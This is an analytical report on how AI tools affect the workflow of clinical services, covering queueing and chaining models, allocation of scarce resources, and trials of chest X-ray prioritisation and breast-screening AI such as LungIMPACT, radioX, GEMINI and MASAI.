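A tool can also shorten the average task but lengthen the average wait. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how with a standard queueing model, in which tasks reach a single team at random times. In their example, a task done by hand takes about an hour, with little variation. With AI, someone spends half an hour checking a draft, and 85% of tasks need no further work. In the other 15%, an error slips through and comes back as repair work, which takes another 2.3 hours on average. The average task with AI therefore takes 0.85 hours.

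If tasks arrive at a rate of λ an hour and each takes a time *T*, the average wait before the team starts on a task is:

wait = λ × (average of *T*²) ÷ (2 × (1 − λ × average of *T*))

Because the formula squares *T*, a three-hour task counts nine times as much as a one-hour task. Long tasks do this much damage because more people arrive while one is under way, and each of them has longer to wait. The average of *T*² is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI, which gives these waits:

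| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The AI hurts a team with time to spare but helps a team near its limit. In a saturated clinic, where the aim is to see as many patients as possible, output depends only on the average task length and would rise by 18%.

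If more than one task arrives per hour, the team in this example can't keep up by hand, and the queue keeps growing. AI can prevent this only if checking and repairing its output takes less time, on average, than doing the task by hand, and if enough tasks go through the AI. At 1.1 tasks an hour, at least 61% of them must. The AI's drafting speed doesn't affect whether the team can keep up.

When the queue is long, each minute spent checking a draft delays everyone still waiting, so in the model a sensible reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked. A clinic may therefore do the least checking on its busiest days, when the cases may also be harder.

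Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration, and none come from a clinic. They also warn that if people outside the measured team do the repair work, the AI appears to take less staff time than it does. An autonomous AI avoids the checking time, but its errors can also create work later. By the estimate above, about five of the 331 people whom the AI sent home in Rangpur had disease that a specialist would have to deal with later.

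### Chains of AI steps

If checking takes up most of the human time, checking less often saves time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand or let an AI do it and check the result. An AI can also do several neighbouring steps in a row, called a chain, after which a person checks only the final output. If that output is wrong, the AI restarts the chain. The expected human time for a chain is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds.

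One of their examples has three steps, with these costs in units of time:

| Step | By hand | One check of the AI's work | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

When each step is assigned separately, A and B are cheaper by hand. A costs 25 by hand and 25 ÷ 0.95 = 26.3 with the AI, while B costs 6 by hand and 3.5 ÷ 0.3 = 11.7 with the AI. C is cheaper with the AI, at 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4, which brings the total to 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three steps as a chain, it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.257, and the cost is 4 ÷ 0.257 = 15.6, less than half as much.

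Letting the AI run straight through from A to C saves checking its work on A, which takes as long as doing A by hand. Somebody would have to do that check before a person could take over at B, so B goes to the AI even though it fails at it 70% of the time. A manager who assigned each task separately to whichever does it better, a person or an AI, would miss this arrangement.

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the lowest-cost plan is to do every step by hand, at a cost of 28. If the two steps that the AI does fairly well are next to each other, it can do both with one check, and the cost falls to 24.2.

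Chains also make the returns to better AI uneven. In another example there are two steps, and the AI's quality is a number between 0 and 1. It succeeds at the easy step with a probability equal to its quality, and at the hard step with a probability equal to its quality raised to the eleventh power. Below 0.5, the cheapest plan uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 the AI does the easy step, and above that it does both as a chain. The costs work out as follows:

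| AI quality | Lowest cost | Saving from the last 0.1 of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Better AI never raises the cost, but the extra saving from each improvement goes up and down. A hospital whose AI improved from 0.6 to 0.9 might reasonably conclude that further gains in accuracy would save little, even though the next improvement, to 1.0, would make a different arrangement worthwhile. The hospital would get most of the saving from that improvement only if it changed the arrangement. If it kept a person on the hard step, it would save just 0.4.

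*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It assumes that task qualities multiply, so one bad task spoils the whole product, and that workers spend the time they save on their remaining tasks. Automating one task then changes the value of automating the others, and it can be best to automate several at once even when the technology improves smoothly.

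I'm less sure how far the chain model applies to diagnosis. In that model, a failed attempt only requires another check, the check catches every failure, and each new attempt has an independent chance of success. But a program that misreads a scan will often misread it again, and an error that gets past the check may harm a patient. The supporting evidence comes from business processes and general occupational data. Demirer and colleagues, who did not study clinics, find that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, and that AI does less of the work where the suitable steps are scattered.

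### Deciding who gets a scarce place

Besides doing some of the steps, AI can influence which patients get a scan or a bed when there aren't enough. Here too, a model's value depends on the rule that turns its scores into decisions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) uses the term "allocation gap" for the common finding that better predictions don't lead to better outcomes for patients. The paper simulates 500 emergency patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. The predictive model has an AUROC of 0.85 throughout, which means that it ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who won't 85% of the time. One rule gives slots and beds to patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold until none are left. Another gives them to the patients who would benefit most, judged by how much a slot or bed would reduce their risk and how severe their condition is. Over 100 runs, the benefit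 rule produced 18–25% more total utility than the threshold rule, and its advantage grew as slots and beds became scarcer.

A patient at lower risk can benefit more from a monitored bed than one at higher risk. Suppose one patient has an 80% risk of deteriorating, which a bed would cut to 75%, and another has a 40% risk, which a bed would cut to 10%. A rule based on risk gives the bed to the first patient, even though it would lower the second patient's risk by six times as much.

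We can learn little from the size of the advantage, however, because the simulation scores both rules on the utility measure that the benefit rule is designed to maximise, so that rule was bound to do well. The benefit rule also uses information about severity and treatment effects that the threshold rule ignores. A real hospital would have to estimate those effects, which is harder than predicting risk and might itself need a more capable model. Ferzana describes the simulation as a conceptual demonstration, and that seems right.

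Instead of improving its model, a service can sometimes add capacity. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options for a service that wants to find the people in greatest need but can assess only some of the population. Their prediction-access ratio is the improvement from assessing slightly more people divided by the improvement from slightly better predictions. When the ratio is above 1, the service finds more of the people in need through a small increase in capacity than through an equal increase in accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of variation in outcomes that the model explains.

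In their mathematical model, the ratio is above 1 over most of the range where real services operate. Better prediction has the larger effect when the predictive model explains almost none of the variation, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need.

They also tested this on records of German jobseekers, using a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Assessing the 10% of people with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of the people who stayed unemployed for over a year, and assessing 25% found 56%. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1–8% fewer of them than the model did.

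Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied jobseekers and count no harm from assessing somebody who turns out not to need help, but in medicine a false alarm can lead to a biopsy. The ratio also leaves out cost, so a planner has to compare it with the relative price of the two options. Adding ten points of capacity may mean employing more radiologists for years, while a software upgrade may be cheap.

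### Coordination work

The models above take a list of steps and work out who should do each. Ercole instead studies which health workers do most of the work of coordinating them. His data come from O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation and how often people do them. He gave each distinct task from the health occupations to a language model, GPT-4.1, without the job title. GPT-4.1 assigned the task to one of four kinds of coordination and scored how much coordination it takes to do once, from 0 to 5. He then averaged the scores, giving more weight to frequent tasks.

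| | Clinicians | Non-clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Average coordination score (0–5) | 3.35 | 2.79 |
| Share of tasks: finding information | 27% | 18% |
| Share of tasks: reaching decisions with others | 7% | 1% |
| Share of tasks: monitoring and checking | 35% | 40% |
| Share of tasks: adapting and replanning | 31% | 40% |

A randomly chosen clinical occupation has a higher average score than a randomly chosen non-clinical one about 86% of the time. Clinicians also have clearly larger shares of information-finding and decision-making. The differences in monitoring and replanning could be due to chance.

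Ercole suggests that tools for finding information and reaching decisions may therefore help clinicians more than general-purpose documentation tools. He adds that it can make sense to move coordination work from clinicians to other staff, even if the total amount of work stays the same, because clinicians' time is scarce. In Rangpur, examination work similarly moved from specialists to camera operators.

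The study is a weak basis for choosing tools, though. Ercole doesn't claim that the language model's labels are correct, and he reports no comparison with human coders. Removing the job title may not have hidden the occupation, since a task such as prescribing medication makes it obvious, and the model could have scored the task according to what it associates with doctors. The weights reflect how often people do a task, not how long it takes, so we can't convert a gap of 0.57 points into minutes. And because he didn't measure any clinic's output, we can't tell from the scores whether reducing coordination work would let anyone see more patients.

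## Why did AI prioritization of chest X-rays not speed up lung cancer diagnosis?

In England, people with symptoms that could mean lung cancer usually have a chest X-ray first. If it looks suspicious, they have a CT scan, which shows the lungs in far more detail, and then go to a specialist clinic. Under national guidance, the CT should follow within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. Hospitals rarely manage this. In April 2025, the median wait was two days for a GP's patient to get an X-ray report and 15 days for a chest CT.

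The LungIMPACT trial tested whether AI could shorten the diagnostic process by moving abnormal X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs requested between July 2023 and December 2024 for patients at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals.

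As in Rangpur, the trial randomised whole days and used the same software on all of them. The software, Qure.ai's qXR, looks for 29 kinds of abnormality. It marked up the images every day, and whoever wrote the report could see the markings. On intervention days only, it also sent an alert to the reporting worklist about each X-ray that looked abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. The radiographers who took the X-rays could raise a concern themselves on any day, and this sometimes led to a CT the same day.

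### Faster reports but no faster diagnosis

| Median time from X-ray to: | Control days | Intervention days |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (X-rays coded as needing one) | 7 days | 6 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

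Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people, and the stage at diagnosis was similar in both groups.

Woznitza and colleagues call the result conclusive, which is fair for the ten-day reduction in time to diagnosis that they designed the trial to detect. A smaller reduction is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly a week either way. The estimate for time to CT is more precise, with an interval from 7% shorter to 2% longer.

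The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes every later scan, many of them unrelated to the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues therefore also analyzed only the scans done within 14 days, and the median was eight days in both groups. This comparison could miss a real effect. For example, a scan moved from day 20 to day 10 would now be included, but it wouldn't lower the median because day 10 is still later than day eight.

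On intervention days, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on control days. This is weak evidence that prioritisation got a few more people scanned early. Chance is an unlikely explanation according to a simple significance test, but that test does not account for the trial randomising days rather than patients, and this is one of many comparisons that could be made with the data.

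### Where the time goes

The 12.9 hours saved on the median report are about 1% of the 46 days from X-ray to diagnosis. Some patients with suspicious X-rays will have gained more, because their X-rays moved up the queue. But even instant reports would have saved the typical patient only the 47 hours that reports took on control days, or about 4% of the time to diagnosis. A quarter of the reports on control days took more than 99 hours, so instant reporting could have saved a minority of patients four days or more.

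That calculation assumes that every step after the report would have taken as long as before. Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, told UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the study, that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next". He listed telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting to discuss the case. The paper similarly explains that trusts had limited capacity both to report X-rays immediately and to organise the tests and appointments that follow.

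Only 172 patients had a CT on the same day as their X-ray, 88 on intervention days and 84 on control days. The figures for a CT within 72 hours were 241 and 236. Half of the urgent referrals came at least two weeks after the X-ray, although the typical report took about two days. Some of those referrals probably had another cause, such as a later visit to the GP, but many patients seem to have lost more time between the report and the referral than waiting for the report.

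A shortage of scanners may be only part of the problem. The five trusts did 2,766 CTs within 14 days of an X-ray over about 370 working days, an average of one or two per trust per day. The trust in Leicester, which took more than half of the X-rays, would have had more. Fitting in that many scans sounds feasible. It may be harder to keep a slot free for a patient who has not yet arrived, and to have staff on hand who can read the X-ray and book the scan before the patient goes home. The trial timed the main milestones but not the smaller steps between them, so we can't say how much each contributed to the delay.

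### An earlier trial with same-day scans and no AI

Some of the same researchers had already tested a different change, immediate reporting by radiographers, without AI. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes radioX, a trial covering 8,682 X-rays requested by GPs at Homerton University Hospital in London in 2017 and 2018.

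In Britain, radiographers with extra training can write X-ray reports. Three of them did so in this trial, and they could request CTs without going through a doctor. The researchers randomised half-day sessions to immediate or standard reporting. In immediate sessions, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left the department, and anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious was offered a CT the same day. In standard sessions, the report followed within 24 hours.

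The median time from X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days in the immediate group and 63 days in the standard group (p = 0.03). Reporting speed can't directly explain this gap, because the standard group's median reporting time was only one hour. The difference was that patients in the immediate group were still in the building when their reports were ready. Fifteen of the people with lung cancer had a CT on the day of their X-ray.

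In radioX, reports that came about an hour sooner were associated with diagnosis 31 days sooner, while in LungIMPACT, reports that came 13 hours sooner were associated with diagnosis at most two days sooner. An hour matters a great deal if it allows the patient to be scanned the same day instead of having to come back.

But the 31-day figure is much less certain than any result in LungIMPACT. Only 49 people in radioX had lung cancer, 27 in the immediate group and 22 in the standard group, and all were patients at one hospital. The researchers had expected a difference of 11 days, and when the effect measured in a small trial is much larger than expected, the true effect is often smaller. They had also planned to measure time to treatment but switched to time to diagnosis, which they considered easier to define.

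The gain was uneven too. The slowest quarter of patients gained little, waiting at least 70 days in the immediate group and at least 78 in the standard group. Among people with an urgent referral who turned out not to have cancer, the immediate group was discharged no sooner than the standard group (30 days compared with 27). However, the median at a neighbouring hospital with ordinary reporting was also 63 days, which suggests that the standard group was not unusually slow, although that hospital had only 11 cases.

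The radiographers' reports were about as accurate as those of the hospital's radiologists. When a radiographer and a radiologist disagreed, independent specialists sided with each about equally often. So a hospital that can't find enough radiologists to report X-rays on the spot may be able to train radiographers to do it.

### Would a more accurate model have helped?

Woznitza and colleagues argue that a somewhat better model would not have changed the result of LungIMPACT, because qXR already flagged the vast majority of the cancers. Their data on the 558 people with lung cancer bear this out:

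| Human report | AI result | People with cancer | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 |

The AI result was abnormal for 503 of the 558 patients with cancer (90%). A perfect model would have moved the other 55 up the queue too, but they would have gained only a faster report. False alarms matter more, because too many healthy people on the priority list would delay reports for the people with cancer. Still, even a model with no false alarms could at best have given every patient with cancer an instant report, which would have saved the typical patient two days.

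The argument holds for prioritisation, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant for lung cancer diagnosis in general. In 53 cases, the AI classed the X-ray as abnormal but the person reporting it, who could see the AI's markings, called it normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. If they had been diagnosed as quickly as the first group in the table, the average wait across all 558 patients would have fallen by about six days, three times as much as instant reporting would save the typical patient. Six days is a rough upper limit because "abnormal" here means abnormal for any reason, so the AI may have flagged an enlarged heart in somebody whose cancer was not visible.

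To gain those days, a hospital would have to act on some of the flags that its own staff dismiss, which it could do only if the model produced far fewer false alarms. The AI's results differed from the human report on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). On 11,284 of these, the AI reported an opacity, a pale patch with many possible causes, where the reviewers found none. On 5,783, it wrongly reported a nodule, a small round spot that is sometimes an early cancer. Ordering a CT for each of these false alarms would overwhelm the scanners.

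The paper gives a specificity of 40% for opacities, but this covers only the X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed about something. If the two agreed that none of the other X-rays showed an opacity, overall specificity would be about 87%. The true figure must be lower, because some of those X-rays will have shown opacities that both picked up, but it is probably well above 40%.

Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements and found something to act on in 4,994 (19%), most often a minor finding for the GP to follow up. The paper's abstract gives 6,750 actionable cases, but this seems to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. Not all the actionable cases were mistakes by the person who wrote the report. A report could identify a tumour correctly and still count as a disagreement because the AI had also flagged the heart. Woznitza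 and colleagues know of only a few definite human errors.

The reviews were a safety measure for the trial, and an ordinary hospital would not repeat them on this scale. In routine use, the added work is looking at false alarms. Staff in LungIMPACT said they could dismiss most of these quickly. The trial did not measure how long this took, and comparing its two groups would not show it because staff saw the AI's markings in both.

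### Before-and-after studies

Every group in LungIMPACT used AI, so the trial shows only what prioritisation added to an AI that staff were already using. It did not test whether the AI's markings made reports more accurate or sped up patients' progress. Woznitza and colleagues think a comparison with no AI would also have shown no meaningful difference in time to CT. They plan to compare AI with no AI in a secondary analysis, as part of their work on costs.

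Several British hospitals have compared their results before and after introducing chest X-ray AI, and some look better for the technology. In NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland, the average time to treatment for lung cancer fell from 58 to 51 days. Storey and colleagues (2025) found that the time from X-ray to chest CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days at one NHS trust.

Both services also redesigned their pathways when they introduced the software. Grampian added a radiologist, administrative support and a "navigator" to guide patients from one step to the next. The extra staff could explain the whole improvement, and given the results of radioX and LungIMPACT, they seem a more likely cause than the software. The new pathway cost £3.59 more per X-ray, and its evaluation included only 68 people with lung cancer. The Scottish Health Technologies Group (SHTG, 2024) judged the evidence on faster treatment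 inconclusive.

England's AI Diagnostic Fund has put chest-imaging AI into about half of NHS trusts. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three researchers who evaluated the programme, reports mixed results. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that proved highly suspicious for cancer. Some trusts followed up more patients than before, and others followed up fewer. Outcomes were better in trusts without major CT capacity problems, as we would expect if waits for CT scans were delaying patients elsewhere. Overall costs were slightly lower than before, but the gain in patients' health was negligible.

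In June 2026, less than three months after LungIMPACT appeared, the British government announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) cites early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". This comparison is of little use because the first figure is an average and the second covers only the most complex cases. The four-day reduction is also in the wait for a report, which LungIMPACT found could shorten without an earlier diagnosis.

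The announcement describes the software mainly as a second check for radiologists, a use LungIMPACT did not test, so it doesn't directly contradict the trial. But Woznitza and colleagues recommend leaving worklist prioritisation out of such deployments, because it adds cost and complexity and has no effect on the lung cancer pathway.

### The Glasgow trial

RADICAL, a second randomised trial of qXR, has collected its data but has not yet published the software's effect on time to CT. The University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study* reports that the trial evaluated 87,000 X-rays in nine Glasgow hospitals, and lists four papers as still in writing. The hospitals introduced the software in three groups, two months apart.

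Unlike LungIMPACT, RADICAL also changed what could happen after a suspicious X-ray. Normally the result goes to the patient's GP, who then requests a CT. Under the new arrangement, hospital office staff could phone the patient directly and arrange the scan. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (2026), Steel, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 16 staff and held discussions with eight patients. Staff believed that people with suspected cancer were now getting a CT within a few days, and both patients with lung cancer said they had got theirs that quickly.

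Those are impressions from a handful of people, and three of the radiologists also said the software slowed their reading. One guessed that their weekly total might have fallen from 1,500 X-rays to 1,400, or by about 7%. Even if the trial finds that patients reach CT sooner, it will be hard to tell how much the AI contributed, because each hospital got the software and the new booking arrangement together.

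### When a flag leads to a same-day appointment

A US breast-screening study shows more clearly what can happen when an AI flag triggers a faster next step. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a city hospital that treats many people with public insurance or none. Women there normally go home after a screening mammogram, and a radiologist reads it later in a batch. Anyone with a suspicious result must return for more images and may need a third visit for a biopsy.

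The researchers used Mirai, a free, open-source model that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to have breast cancer within a year. It scored all 4,145 women in the study, and a threshold meant to pick out the top 10% flagged 525 (12.7%). Flagged women could have their mammogram read while they waited and, if necessary, have extra images the same day, but only on enrolment days; on control days, the flag did not change their care.

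On enrolment days, Mirai flagged 115 women, and 100 of them joined the study. Radiologists read 94 of the mammograms immediately and asked for more images in 31 cases, and 26 of those women had them the same day. The flagged women on control days provide the comparison:

| Median time from mammogram to: | Flagged, control days | Flagged, enrolment days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening result | 3.2 hours | 13 minutes |
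| End of diagnostic imaging | 35.5 days | 1.3 hours |
| Biopsy | 59 days | 20 days |

As in radioX, the faster reading saved only a few hours, and the large gain came from women not having to make another appointment. The six women with cancer in the fast-track group had a median time to biopsy of 5.6 days, compared with 73.6 days for the ten flagged women with cancer on control days. Women who weren't flagged waited about as long on enrolment days as on control days, so the fast track doesn't seem to have delayed them.

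A hospital with enough staff and rooms could give every woman a same-day service without AI. Mirai's contribution was to select who should get it when there wasn't enough for everyone. The eighth of the women it flagged included 17 of the 25 whose cancers the screening found, whereas a random eighth would have included about three. With a weaker model, the same appointments would have sped up fewer cancer diagnoses. Accuracy matters much more in this role than it did in LungIMPACT, because a flag shortens the patient's wait by weeks rather than hours.

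The study has weaknesses. The researchers did not assign the days at random, and they compared women who had agreed to take part with a control group that had not been asked. The times to biopsy are very rough because they are based on only six and ten cancers. Radiologists also knew that the fast-tracked women were at high risk, and they asked for more images in 31% of cases, compared with 21.5% among flagged women on control days. Chung and colleagues point out that extra images are easier to order while the patient is still there. If the fast track does encourage more imaging, it uses up some of the capacity it depends on. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for the fall from five weeks to about an hour, which follows almost automatically from doing the imaging on the same day.

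*Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a similar arrangement with a different model in a randomised study of 1,000 women. According to Chung and colleagues, the threshold in that study was expected to flag 14% of women but flagged 29%, and radiologists read about 44 flagged mammograms immediately for each cancer they fast-tracked, compared with about 17 with Mirai. The difference may reflect the models, the thresholds or the women, and it is based on three cancers in one study and six in the other.

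### How many X-rays to flag

Woznitza and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chest X-rays. A human would immediately read every X-ray the AI flagged, and the patient would have follow-up tests if the reader agreed with the AI. Whether a hospital could keep up would depend heavily on how many X-rays the AI flagged.

Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, worked out which AI findings should make an X-ray urgent for seven trusts in Greater Manchester. They used a program from Annalise.ai, a company that employs one of the paper's authors. The program can report 124 findings, and the hospital decides which of them make an X-ray urgent. The team ran it on 13,802 X-rays requested by GPs, without showing anyone the results, and on 1,282 older X-rays from people with lung cancer.

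| Findings that make an X-ray urgent | Share of GPs' X-rays flagged | Share of visible cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 most closely linked to cancer | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 21.6% | 95.9% |
| All 41 considered | 37.9% | 97.3% |

The last column probably overstates performance slightly, because it covers only cancers where the original human report had already noted an abnormality. All three rows use the same model, so a hospital can more than triple the number of urgent X-rays without changing its software. If 1% of patients have a visible cancer, as Bramley and colleagues assume, going from 32 findings to 41 adds more than 1,100 urgent readings for each additional cancer flagged.

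The Manchester clinicians chose the list of 32, which seems reasonable when the AI only changes the order of the queue. If someone had to read each flagged X-ray before the patient went home, a department taking 100 of these X-rays a day would have to do about 22 immediate readings with that list and 11 with the shortest one. A hospital with staff for only a dozen immediate readings would probably do better with the shortest list, even though more of the cancers would then wait in the ordinary queue.

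## How much does the effect of one breast-screening model depend on where it is used?

Breast screening allows the closest comparison of AI roles, because researchers have tried the same AI in several of them and counted the human reads, recalls and cancers each time. In most European programmes, two trained readers, usually radiologists, look at every mammogram. This double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). It also doubles the reading work, nearly all of which is for women without cancer, since screening typically finds cancer in fewer than ten of every 1,000.

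Before recalling a woman for more tests, most programmes use either arbitration by another reader or a consensus meeting, in which two or more readers review the doubtful cases together. Some programmes do neither. In Córdoba, Spain, one reader's suspicion is enough for a recall, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023).

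An AI can take one of several places in this process:

- Extra reader: two people read every mammogram as usual, and the AI can only add cases for people to look at again.
- Second reader: the AI replaces one of the two people, and a person settles disagreements.
- Sorter: the AI's score determines whether one person or two read the mammogram.
- Sole reader of low-risk cases: nobody looks at the mammograms with the lowest scores.

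It can also mark suspicious areas on the image, either as its only job or alongside one of these roles.

### One model in 17 workflows

GEMINI, which took place at NHS Grampian in Aberdeen in 2023, compared several workflows for Mia, a program from Kheiron Medical Technologies. It used Mia at four operating points, from OP1, which flags the fewest women, to OP4, which flags the most. All 10,889 women had ordinary double reading by readers who didn't see the AI's results during the reading.

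Only one of the 17 workflows was live. In it, two or three senior readers looked again at the mammogram of each woman whom the first readers had cleared but Mia had flagged at OP2. They reviewed 1,345 women (12.4%) and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Ordinary reading had found cancer in 106 other women.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* simulates the other workflows by combining Mia's stored results with the readers' decisions. In full triage, Mia replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. In negative triage, it does so only when both Mia and the first reader clear the woman. The main workflow combines negative triage with the live extra read.

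| Mia's role | Operating point | Human reads | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader (live) | OP2 | +6% | +11.3% | +11 |
| Extra reader | OP1 | +4% | +9.3% | +10 |
| Full triage | OP1 | −44% | −5.8% | −1 |
| Negative triage | OP3 | −37% | −12.2% | 0 |
| Negative triage and extra reader | OP3 and OP2 | −31% | −0.8% | +11 |

The two rows at OP1 compare roles for the same model, threshold and women. Moving Mia from extra reader to full triage changes the number of reads by 48 percentage points. Recalls rise when Mia is an extra reader and fall under full triage, but full triage detects 11 fewer cancers, counting those that only the extra reader would have caught and those that triage missed.

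Changing Mia's threshold within a role affects the number of reads less than changing its role. As an extra reader, Mia adds 4% to the reads at OP1 and 6% at OP2. Negative triage reduces reads by 37% at OP3, and the published ranges imply reductions of about 40% at OP2 and 25% at OP4. The widest gap between thresholds within a role is therefore about 15 percentage points, compared with about 46 between the two roles at OP2.

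The effect also depends on how many people do each extra review. The 6% increase for the live workflow is based on one person per review. Two or three people actually did each one, so the true increase was about 12% to 18%. The main workflow likewise saves 31% of reads with one reviewer, 25% with two and 19% with three. Going from one reviewer to three reduces the saving as much as moving negative triage from OP3 to OP4 does.

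A more capable model would have helped the extra reader. Mia analyzes only the current mammogram, and in 53.6% of the cases they dismissed, the senior readers did so because nothing had changed since the previous one. A model that reliably compared the two could have avoided nearly 700 of the 1,345 reviews, cutting the extra work from 6% to about 3%. Such a model may be hard to build. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of another commercial model in which adding earlier images made no significant difference to accuracy.

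A service can find more cancers and save work at the same time. In three of the combined workflows, detection rose by 8.5% to 9.4%, recalls fell by 2.9% to 5.6%, and reads fell by 33% to 36%.

But these savings come from a simulation that doesn't account for the possibility that people would read more or less carefully if they knew an AI might be the only other reader. The figures also leave out women whose images never reached Mia because of an IT fault, and 1,260 more whose mammograms it was not designed to read. If those 1,260 still had two human readers, the 44% saving would shrink to about 39%. The women's three-year follow-up isn't complete, so nobody yet knows how many cancers both the readers and the AI missed.

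### Sorting mammograms between one reader and two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested in actual screening a rule that used AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading without AI. ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas.

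The results are in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*:

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human reads | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

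Reads fell by 44%, nearly all because of the sorting rule. Transpara gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the mammograms. If two people read those and one person reads the rest, radiologists do 107 reads per 100 women before any consensus meetings, however accurate the scores are. The accuracy of the scores determines whether it is safe for only one person to read the other 93%.

A better model would therefore have saved hardly any more work in this role. In the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Transpara's version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. If the top group stayed the same size, the upgrade would send more cancers to two readers but leave the number of reads unchanged. Even a perfect model could save only the second read of that 7%, unless the hospital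 also let it clear some women without a radiologist.

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with fewer readers, and the additional cancers were mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of knowing the scores, because the AI group had both. Hernström and colleagues let the scores influence the radiologists, hoping to make them more alert when cancer was likely and less prone to false alarms when it was unlikely.

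Radiologists' experience with the software may also have mattered. Lång and colleagues found a 20% increase in detection among the first 80,000 women. Subtracting their counts from the final counts gives an increase of nearly 60% among the remaining women. The difference could be due to chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had learned to work with the AI and trusted it more. If so, the same model in the same role became more useful as its users gained practice.

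The final results concern interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, which is called noninferiority, but it did not show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

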